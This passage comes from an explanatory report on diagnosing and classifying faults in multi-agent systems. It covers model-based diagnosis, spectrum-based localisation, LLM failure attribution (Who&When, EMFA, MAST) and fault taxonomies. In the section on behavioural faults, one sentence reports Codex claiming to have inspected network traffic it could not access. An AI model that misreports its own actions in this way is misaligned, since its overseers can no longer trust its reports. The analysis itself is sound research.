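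The model for this purpose describes correct coordination, so nobody has to list the possible faults in advance. Kalech's objection to such lists is that they don't scale as the number of possible interactions grows. In the scheduler, the procedure could work like this:

1. The engineer states which agents must agree. Everybody's assistant must have the same day for the same meeting.
2. A diagnosing agent collects the records. Ines's assistant has Wednesday, while Ben's, Carla's and Dev's have Tuesday.
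3. It lists the conflicting pairs, which are Ines–Ben, Ines–Carla and Ines–Dev.
4. It searches for the smallest set of agents that includes at least one member of every pair. Here, that is Ines's assistant alone.

This is a consistency-based diagnosis because setting the suspect aside leaves the remaining records consistent. An abductive diagnosis must also specify what would restore the coordination, such as changing Ines's record to Tuesday.

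The smallest explanation can be wrong. If Ines moved the meeting to Wednesday and the network lost all three corrections, her assistant is the only one with the right day. The method reveals the disagreement, but someone still has to check where each record came from.

Kalech proved that both kinds of diagnosis are NP-hard, so the work required by any known algorithm grows steeply in the worst cases. In a team of 20 agents, there are more than a million possible sets of suspects, and in a team of 100 there are about 10³⁰. In experiments with teams of physical robots, Kalech found that methods generally had to trade correctness against the amount of computation.

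The second half of the thesis is about why agents disagree. Every agent can report its beliefs, or one diagnosing agent can infer from the others' behaviour what they might believe and question them about those beliefs. Having one agent sort out the possibilities reduced the number of messages, but the running time depended more on how much the agents reasoned about each other. For large teams, Kalech reduced both messages and running time by asking only for the most relevant information and diagnosing a few representative agents.

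Asking Ben's silent assistant about its records could reveal that no acceptance had arrived, but the assistant couldn't answer if it had crashed. The method also needs a disagreement to start from, and the records contain none when every assistant has adopted the same false belief about a closed meeting room.

### Looking for agents that misbehave when the system fails

Spectrum-based fault localisation requires no model of how the agents coordinate. Programmers developed it to find bugs in ordinary code by counting which parts of a program run in failed tests but not in successful ones. Agents are active all the time, so a record of which ones ran would contain little information. Passos, Abreu and Rossetti (2015), in *Spectrum-Based Fault Localisation for Multi-Agent Systems*, instead recorded when each agent behaved unexpectedly:

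1. Run the system many times from several starting positions.
2. For each time step, mark whether the whole system performed as expected, and whether each agent did.
3. Discard the steps in which all the agents behaved as expected or none did, since these can't tell one agent from another.
4. Give each agent a suspicion score and rank the agents by it.

There are many formulas for the score. One of the best in their tests was the Jaccard coefficient:

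suspicion = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here, *a* counts the steps in which the agent misbehaved and the system failed, *b* those in which the agent misbehaved but the system did not fail, and *c* those in which the system failed although the agent behaved as expected. Passos and colleagues illustrate this with five agents, of which agent 5 has a bug in how it calculates distances. After discarding the uninformative steps from two short runs, they have these counts:

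| Agent | *a* | *b* | *c* | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

Agent 5 never misbehaved without the system failing, and it comes out well ahead.

The main experiment used 25 agents that search for gold nuggets and carry them to a depot. Passos and colleagues planted faults, such as an agent that always goes for the farthest nugget, and compared 42 formulas for ranking the agents. Accuracy was 100% when a formula ranked the faulty agent first and 0% when it ranked that agent last. The best ten formulas had an average accuracy of 96.26%. At that accuracy, a developer would inspect an average of about 0.9 healthy agents before reaching the faulty one, compared with twelve in a random order.

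This is a very good result, but the conditions were favourable. Passos and colleagues decided when an agent was misbehaving by comparing the gold it carried with the average from a correct version of the system, which a developer hunting for an unknown fault usually doesn't have. Their tests also included few faults that spread, such as a faulty agent sending a working agent to the wrong place, and they warn that such cascades might reduce the accuracy. If Ines's false report about the meeting room makes Ben's assistant misbehave in exactly the same steps, both get the same score.

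The ranking also treats agents as black boxes. A developer may use it to trace the failure to Ben's assistant, but still needs observations like those in the table of pairs to tell whether the cause is a bug, a crash or a missing rule.

### Looking for suspicious sequences

The same kind of counting can be applied to sequences of actions, which may involve several agents. Duminică's bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Interaction Pattern-Based Fault Localization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), used 987 recorded runs of language-model systems from the MAST collection. A program reduced each run's log to a sequence of actions of eight kinds, such as making a request, planning, acting and failing a check. Duminică then ranked short sequences by how closely their presence was associated with failed runs.

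In MetaGPT, the top four-step sequence was a request, a plan, an action and a failed check. It occurred in 98 failed runs. A language model judged that its first occurrence contained the initiating fault in 68.4% of those runs, compared with 15.3% for random stretches of the same runs. For AG2, another framework, the figures were 63.4% and 20.9%.

The sequence is therefore a better place to start reading than a random page of the log. However, MetaGPT's top sequence is the normal workflow up to the first rejected work, and a developer might well start there anyway. Comparing the sequence with the first failed check in each run would have been a harder test than comparing it with random stretches. The verdicts also come from a single language model, because the collection has no labels for where each fault began. On HyperAgent, a third framework, that model found the initiating fault in only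 two of nine runs, too few to support a conclusion.

Duminică also examined 186 HyperAgent runs on one software repair. Successful and failed runs both reached the right function, so the sequences could help show when a run went wrong, but not which line of code was wrong.

### Asking a language model who was at fault

Logs of language-model agents are mostly readable text, so a developer can give a log to another model and ask which agent caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 systems. An algorithm generated all but one of the systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One. Three experts labelled each failure with the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong, which took them about 84 hours in total.

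Annotators had to find the decisive error, meaning the earliest action that, done correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. This was hard even for experts, who were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled them by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a model to find the mistake in a log. The model read the whole log at once, judged one step after another until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for identifying the step where the mistake occurred, but its average accuracy was 14.2%, barely better than the about 11.6% expected from random guessing.

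Methods from 2026 do much better. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, present a method called EMFA, which works backwards from the visible failure:

1. It finds the step where the failure became apparent, such as a wrong final answer.
2. It traces which earlier steps supplied the information used there.
3. It marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where one of them corrected it.
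4. It searches separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress.
5. It selects up to four suspects and asks a model, for each one, whether correcting that step would have prevented the failure.

The table compares accuracy on the two parts of Who&When. The GPT-4o judges, including EMFA's, did not know the right answer to the task.

| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
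|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The last row comes from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. A newer model with a plain prompt roughly matches an elaborate method running on an old one. The comparison is loose, because the percentages suggest that Zheng and colleagues tested on about half the cases, perhaps only 28 from Magentic-One. Even the best methods name the wrong step about half the time on the short logs, and more than half the time on the long ones.

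Part of the difficulty is telling a new error from an inherited one. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to find which US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. One agent's code correctly gave Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the answer. Tracing the information back to its origin would lead to the code, which was correct, so BLADE checks whether each agent used its source properly. On 1,228 failed runs, it identified the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than the same model did when reading the whole log at once.

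Zheng and colleagues suggest that models may also fail to report what they have detected. They trained a simple classifier on the internal values of small open models as the models processed the logs. With one model, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the generated cases, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. The classifier was trained on labelled examples and the prompted model was not, so part of the gap may come from that training.

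### When no agent is to blame

Unwanted emergent behaviour is hard to trace with any of these four approaches, because each looks for something wrong with an agent, a step or a short sequence of steps.

Model-based diagnosis needs a conflict between agents, but in the wave of rescheduling, the assistants may agree about every meeting at every moment, and the only problem is that the meetings keep moving. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* describes a swarm that should get past an obstacle but forms a ring and keeps circling it. Every robot correctly obeys its instruction to follow a neighbour, and once the ring has closed, nobody can identify the robots that closed it.

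Spectrum-based localisation needs some agents to behave differently from others. If every agent follows its design, none has a suspicious record. If investigators measure performance instead and find that all the agents are doing badly, the method discards those time steps because they don't distinguish one agent from another. Discarding them helps to find a single faulty agent, but it also removes the evidence of a problem that affects every agent.

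Duminică's sequences can cover an exchange between several agents. But the method only finds patterns that are more common in failed runs, so it would miss a harmful exchange whose steps are just as common in successful runs.

Who&When requires one agent and one step to be identified for every failure. There may be no such step in the case of the two booksellers whose programs drove up the price of a book about flies. If somebody had corrected one price to $40 but left both pricing rules alone, the price would have started to climb again. EMFA's search for loops would help a developer notice a livelock, but it then selects the earliest step that starts or sustains the repetition as the cause. If two robots kept stepping aside for each other in a corridor, it would probably select the first robot's move. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists a dataset called MP-Bench that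 labels several steps per failure. This suits failures with several faulty steps, but still doesn't fit a failure in which every step was reasonable.

As Briot and colleagues pointed out, an outside observer can detect unwanted emergent behaviour more easily than the system itself can. In the scheduler, the observer might count how often each meeting moves in an hour. According to the survey of multi-robot systems, Li and Parker found more faults in a box-pushing team when they monitored it as if it were a single robot than when they monitored each member separately. This supports monitoring the whole system for emergent faults only indirectly, because the faults they injected were communication faults.

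After detecting the wave, the observer could look for its cause by rerunning the same morning with a limit on how many meetings one request may displace, leaving everything else unchanged. If the wave stopped, the cause would lie in how the assistants' rules combine, even though no assistant had broken a rule. An office that owns all its assistants can run this experiment, but nobody could run a similar one on the jokes that Fred and his friends forwarded to each other, because nobody controlled all the mail agents.

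## Other classifications and what the five classes leave out

Even after finding the cause of a failure, a developer often can't easily put it in one of the five classes, because the classes rest on different criteria. Processor faults and communication faults are defined by where they occur, in a machine or a link. A program bug is a mistake in code. Whether a state is unforeseen depends on what the designers thought of, and whether behaviour is emergent depends on whether one looks at single agents or the whole system. A fault can meet several of these criteria, and some faults meet none.

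### One failure, two classes

The lecture slides *Types of faults* describe a failure of the American Patriot missile system in the Gulf War. The Patriot was a mobile launcher meant to operate for a few hours at a time, but one station stayed in the same position for many days. Its software stored the time as a 24-bit whole number, and converting that number became less accurate the longer the system ran. After more than 100 hours, the station tracked incoming missiles wrongly, and a Scud missile got through and killed 28 people.

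The inaccurate conversion was a program bug, but the station was also in an unforeseen state because its designers had not provided for days of continuous operation. Programmers could fix the bug by correcting the conversion, or the crew could avoid the unforeseen state by restarting the system every few hours. According to the slides, the problem was already known, and the corrected software arrived the next day.

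Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of gradual decline software aging, and they include memory leaks. Suppose Ines's assistant keeps a copy of every negotiation and never releases the memory. After three weeks, the assistant runs out of memory and its process crashes. The cause is a program bug, but process crashes and resource shortages both count as processor faults. Restarting the assistant helps for another three weeks. An active replica helps less, since it has processed the same messages and is running out of memory too.

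An organisation that counts its failures by class needs a rule for such cases. One rule would be to record the earliest cause that somebody could repair, which would classify both the Patriot failure and the memory leak as program bugs. But the count would then understate how often processes crash, which the organisation needs to know to decide how many replicas to keep.

### Attacks

Suppose somebody wants to keep Ben out of a decision and sends his assistant two hundred calls for proposals for meetings that will never take place. The assistant blocks one hour after another. When the call for the real meeting arrives, the assistant truthfully replies that Ben has no time. Its code matches its design, its machine is running and the network has delivered every message.

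One could call this an unforeseen state and limit the number of open calls, but the attacker can then look for something the new rule doesn't cover, such as sending the calls under twenty names. Designers can usually ignore a very rare combination of events, but not if an opponent is looking for it. An attacker can also undermine the benefit of replicas, which depends on their failing independently, because someone who can stop one machine may be able to stop all of them at about the same time.

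The flood of calls also comes close to unwanted emergent behaviour, since the harm arises from interaction and every agent, including the attacker's, works as its designer intended. Wagner avoids the confusion by listing deliberate harm separately, but Fedoruk and Deters have no class for it.

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish two faults in an attack. The attack itself is a fault that comes from outside, and the vulnerability is a fault inside the system that lets the attack do harm. A vulnerability can be an ordinary bug, such as a program that doesn't check the length of its input. It can also be a decision made to save money or make the system easier to use. The designers of the scheduler, for example, may have let anybody send a call so that people outside the office could arrange meetings. The five classes cover some vulnerabilities but not the attack itself.

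### Describing a fault by its properties

Avižienis and colleagues don't try to put each fault in a single class with a single name. They describe it by eight properties, each with two possible values:

| Property | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Phase in which the fault arises | Development or use |
| Boundary | Inside or outside the system |
| Cause | Nature or people |
| Dimension | Hardware or software |
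| Objective | Malicious or not |
| Intent | Deliberate or not |
| Capability | Accident or incompetence |
| Persistence | Permanent or temporary |

Eight properties with two values each give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but most make no sense. A power surge, for example, has no objective. Avižienis and colleagues consider 31 combinations likely. Five are natural faults, six are malicious, and 20 are mistakes and bad decisions by people who meant no harm. They also sort the 31 into development faults, physical faults and interaction faults. These groups overlap. A manufacturing defect in a chip, for example, is both a development fault and a physical one.

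The scheduler's five original failures show how this works. In the table, the assistants, their machines and the network count as one system. The table is based on the assumptions that a worn-out disk stopped the initiator's machine and that electrical interference from outside destroyed the confirmation.

| Failure | Phase | Boundary | Cause | Dimension | Intent | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
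| Assistant offers an hour in the middle of a long appointment | Development | Inside | People | Software | Not deliberate | Permanent |
| Assistant has no rule for two acceptances at once | Development | Inside | People | Software | Not deliberate | Permanent |
| Initiator's machine goes down | Use | Inside | Nature | Hardware | – | Permanent |
| Confirmation never arrives | Use | Outside | Nature | Hardware | – | Temporary |
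| Urgent request sets off a wave of rescheduling | Development | Inside | People | Software | Deliberate | Permanent |

None of the five classes of fault is malicious, unlike the two hundred false calls. The human mistakes count as accidents unless someone shows that the developers were not competent to do the job. Avižienis and colleagues expect that showing this may take a board of inquiry or a court.

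The wave of rescheduling counts as deliberate because the designers chose to let important meetings displace less important ones. According to Avižienis and colleagues, deliberate faults without malice usually come from trade-offs, and people often recognise them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. This description fits emergent behaviour quite well when the system has one owner. It fits Fred's jokes less well, since nobody made a decision about the whole network and it is hard to say which fault to describe.

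The first two rows are identical, so the scheme doesn't distinguish a program bug from an unforeseen state. Avižienis and colleagues do distinguish omissions from wrong actions, but not as one of the eight properties, and a program bug can also be an omission if the programmer leaves out something that the design requires. To distinguish the two classes, an engineer would have to add a property for whether the design covered the situation.

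However, the properties separate crashes that the five classes combine. A worn-out disk, a power cut and an administrator's wrong setting can all stop the same machine, but they need different treatment. The slides recommend good materials, shielding and cooling against natural faults, and careful development and testing against human ones. Retrying may be enough for a temporary fault, while a permanent one needs a spare component. Potiron and colleagues consider persistence the most useful property for handling faults in a running system, because remedies for temporary faults don't work on permanent ones, and those for permanent faults take too many resources to use every time.

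The scheme also covers some cases that didn't fit the five classes well. The wrong setting on Anthropic's servers was a configuration fault. Avižienis and colleagues describe configuration faults as a broad class of human mistakes during use. They also mention faults caused by installing a new version of a program in a running system, much as an update to OpenAI's client software broke requests from AutoGen.

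Thirty-one combinations are a lot to remember, and a developer who knows only that an assistant has gone silent can't yet fill in most of the values. But the developer can record that a fault is temporary and leave the rest blank until somebody knows more, whereas with the five classes they have to guess or write nothing.

### When an agent may say no

All of these faults involve something that broke, or somebody who made a mistake or meant harm. Potiron and colleagues argue that agents bring another kind, behavioural faults, in which an autonomous agent declines to answer or does something unexpected although nothing is wrong with it. Suppose Ben has a deadline and tells his assistant to ignore every call from outside his team until Friday. The assistant does what he wants, but Ines's assistant, which calls from outside the team, is left waiting for a reply.

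To make room for such cases, Potiron and colleagues added the value "autonomy" to the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues. Six of the new classes cover faults that arise because agents can't predict each other with certainty and have to adapt to this. Another six cover behavioural faults from the viewpoint of a single agent, which has to cope with other agents' "power to say no". The numbering is confusing because the new classes are numbers 26 to 37, but Avižienis and colleagues had already used 26 to 31 for mistakes and bad decisions by people who use or operate a system. Potiron and colleagues seem to have moved or replaced these, since they have 37 classes in total and not 43.

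*From Fault Classification to Fault Tolerance for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2013 book, develops the same argument. It recommends that designers use the extended classification from the start to specify which faults they expect. They could then compare the many methods for handling faults, which is otherwise hard for non-experts.

One could reply that behavioural faults aren't a separate kind. The scheduler's protocol lets an assistant refuse a call, and Ines's assistant would have coped with a refusal, but Ben's assistant didn't answer at all. If the protocol requires an answer to every call, Ben's assistant broke it, and the developer should treat this as a bug. If the protocol doesn't specify what to do when no answer comes, the gap is an unforeseen state. Avižienis and colleagues would call it a specification fault, since they include unwarranted assumptions in that category and the protocol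 assumes that everybody will answer.

This reply seems right when one organisation owns all the agents, because the organisation can write the missing rule and make every assistant follow it. It is weaker when the agents have different owners. The developer of Ines's assistant can foresee that Ben's assistant might not answer and add a timeout, but can't make it answer. Ines then still doesn't get her meeting, even though the specification has no gap and nothing is broken.

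The remedies differ too. Restarting or debugging Ben's assistant wouldn't help. Ines's assistant has to give it a reason to answer, or find somebody else. Wagner, following an earlier economist, defines an actor as free to the extent that its future behaviour is unpredictable to somebody. He argues that forcing actors to be predictable can't solve the resulting problems, and suggests giving them incentives to keep agreements. These remedies suit behavioural faults in general, so there is a decent case for giving such faults their own class in systems with many owners.

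Wrong answers from language models probably need a class of their own. When Codex reported that it had inspected network traffic it had no access to, its behaviour was unpredictable and no line of code was wrong, as with the faults discussed here. But incentives of this kind would hardly have helped, since its owner had no competing interest for it to protect. Better training or an outside check is more likely to help.

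### MAST

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built a classification from records of agents at work instead of from general principles. Six experts read about 150 records, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five frameworks for teams of language-model agents. They started without a list of failures, described what went wrong, and grouped the descriptions until further records yielded no new kinds. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three categories. The researchers then used a language model, OpenAI's o1, to label 1,642 runs from seven frameworks with MAST.

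Before that, three annotators had tested the definitions on 15 runs, in three rounds of five. After each round they discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. In the final rounds their agreement reached 0.88 on a measure called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because most failure modes are absent from most runs, so two annotators who usually answered "absent" would often agree by chance. Suppose two annotators each mark a mode as present in 15% of cases. If they guessed at that rate, they would agree in 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5% of cases. If they agree in 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about 0.76. The o1 annotator had similar results, with 94% accuracy against the human labels and a kappa of 0.77.

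A kappa of 0.88 means that people who worked on the definitions together apply them in much the same way. It doesn't show that the labels identify causes or that the list is complete, which Cemri and colleagues don't claim. The kappa of 0.79 that human annotators reached on two frameworks not used to develop MAST is probably a better guide to how well the definitions apply to other systems.

The three categories have these shares of all the labels:

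- System design issues account for 44.2%. They include disobeying the task, repeating finished steps and not recognising when to stop.
- Inter-agent misalignment accounts for about 32.4%. Agents proceed on wrong assumptions, drift away from the task or act against their own reasoning.
- Task verification accounts for 23.5%. The team stops too early, or checks its result badly or not at all.

A run can have several labels, so the shares depend on which systems fail most often. o1 assigned almost seven labels per run in 200 runs with CodeLlama, a small model from 2023, and about 2.5 per run in 200 runs of the same two frameworks with the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder. A collection without CodeLlama, or with current models, might have a different mix of labels.

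### Failure modes and the five classes

MAST classifies failures, whereas Fedoruk and Deters mostly classify their causes. In one recorded run, a supervisor agent tried to log in to a telephone service through another agent. That agent didn't mention which format the user name needed, the supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. Cemri and colleagues label this withheld information, but they point out that missing information can look the same whether an agent withheld it, ignored a message or lost part of the conversation.

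Mapping one list to the other therefore requires judging the most likely cause. Where the table has "None", the usual cause is a wrong output from the model, with no defect in the surrounding code.

| MAST failure mode | Share of labels | Nearest of the five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeys the task | 11.8% | None |
| Disobeys its role | 1.5% | None |
| Repeats finished steps | 15.7% | Program bug or emergent behaviour |
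| Loses conversation history | 2.8% | Program bug or processor fault |
| Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Program bug or unforeseen state |
| Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Program bug or processor fault |
| Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% | Unforeseen state |
| Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | None |
| Withholds information | 0.85% | None |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | None |
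| Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | None |
| Stops too early | 6.2% | Program bug or unforeseen state |
| Checks the result partly or not at all | 8.2% | Program bug or unforeseen state |
| Checks the result wrongly | 9.1% | None |

The failure modes that fit none of the five classes make up about 46% of the labels. This figure is rough, because badly written prompts could have caused some of these failures, and a mistake in a prompt can be an ordinary program bug. Withheld information is counted here rather than as a communication fault because the agent never wrote the information down, so the network could not have lost it. Even if many of the unclassified failures were counted as program bugs or communication faults, a large part of what goes wrong in these systems would still not fit the five classes well.

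No mode corresponds mainly to a processor or communication fault. This is only weak evidence that such faults are rare, because the annotators worked from conversations, where a crash or a lost message may leave little sign.

Some failure labels also appear in runs that succeeded. For ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company with agents as managers, programmers and reviewers, wrong checking occurred in 20% of successful runs and 25% of failed ones. In those successful runs, an agent had failed but the system had not, in the terms of Avižienis and colleagues. Cemri and colleagues regard two modes, not recognising when to stop and withholding information, as especially likely to make a run fail, because they appeared almost only in failed runs. Judging by the published percentages, this rests on about four runs for the first mode and two for the second, so the evidence is weak.

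### Attempted repairs

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems without changing the model. For AG2, tested on 200 mathematics problems, they first wrote clearer prompts with a section on checking the answer. They then divided the work among a solver, a programmer and a verifier, and let only the verifier end the conversation. For ChatDev, they first changed the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a discussion. They then changed the structure so that work returned for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied all the reviews or the maximum number of rounds was reached.

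| System and test | Original | Better prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |
| ChatDev, 32 programs to write | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval coding test | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

The largest gain was 15.6 percentage points, with ChatDev writing 13 of the 32 programs correctly instead of 8. AG2's new structure made no statistically significant difference with GPT-4.

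Cemri and colleagues conclude that many failures come from the design of the system, and they conjecture that better models alone won't remove them. The repairs are decent evidence for the first claim, since the model stayed the same, but they don't test the second. The difference between CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder suggests that a better model can remove a great many failures in an unchanged system, though it is weak evidence about whether an even better model would remove the rest.

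### Surveys and the Gradient Institute's list

Work on the older agents stays closer to Fedoruk and Deters's classification. *A Survey on Fault Tolerant Multi Agent System* (Arfat and Eassa, 2016) lists failures of agents, machines, processes, software, communication and hardware. These overlap even more than the five classes do, because an agent that stops when its machine crashes is a failed agent, a failed process and a crashed machine. The list has no separate entry for emergent behaviour or attacks, perhaps because the survey is about keeping a system running when parts of it stop.

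Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute in 2025, are interested in almost the opposite. They list six ways in which language-model agents can fail together although one organisation controls them all:

- Cascading reliability failures: one agent's erratic mistakes spread through the network and grow.
- Inter-agent communication failures: agents misinterpret each other, lose information or talk in circles.
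- Monoculture collapse: agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Conformity bias: agents confirm each other's errors and reach a false consensus.
- Deficient theory of mind: an agent makes wrong assumptions about what the others know or want.
- Mixed motive dynamics: each agent sensibly pursues its own objective, and the joint result is poor.

Mixed motives are close to Wagner's emergent problem, and most of the other entries would also disappear if each agent were tested alone. The list therefore splits up what Fedoruk and Deters cover with a single class. It has no entry for a crashed machine. Reid and colleagues also exclude adversarial settings, but they state this as a limit on their scope. They call each entry a failure mode, a mechanism by which a system can fail. A risk also includes how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do, and they leave each organisation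 to judge the severity.

Monoculture collapse fits none of the five classes because it is a relation between faults. If ten assistants misread the same notice, a developer who classifies each misreading separately records ten faults and may miss their common cause. The 2004 definitions, as *Types of faults* presents them, cover this by distinguishing related faults, which share a cause, from independent ones.

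These classifications are most useful at different points in an investigation. The false claim about the closed meeting room, for example, began with one misread notice, and a third assistant wrote it down as confirmed. Under MAST, an annotator might label the third assistant's mistake as wrong checking. Reid and colleagues would look at the false consensus, which the office could prevent by making assistants pass on the source of each claim. To prevent another such misreading, a developer still has to find out whether the first one came from the code that loads the notice or from the model that reads it.
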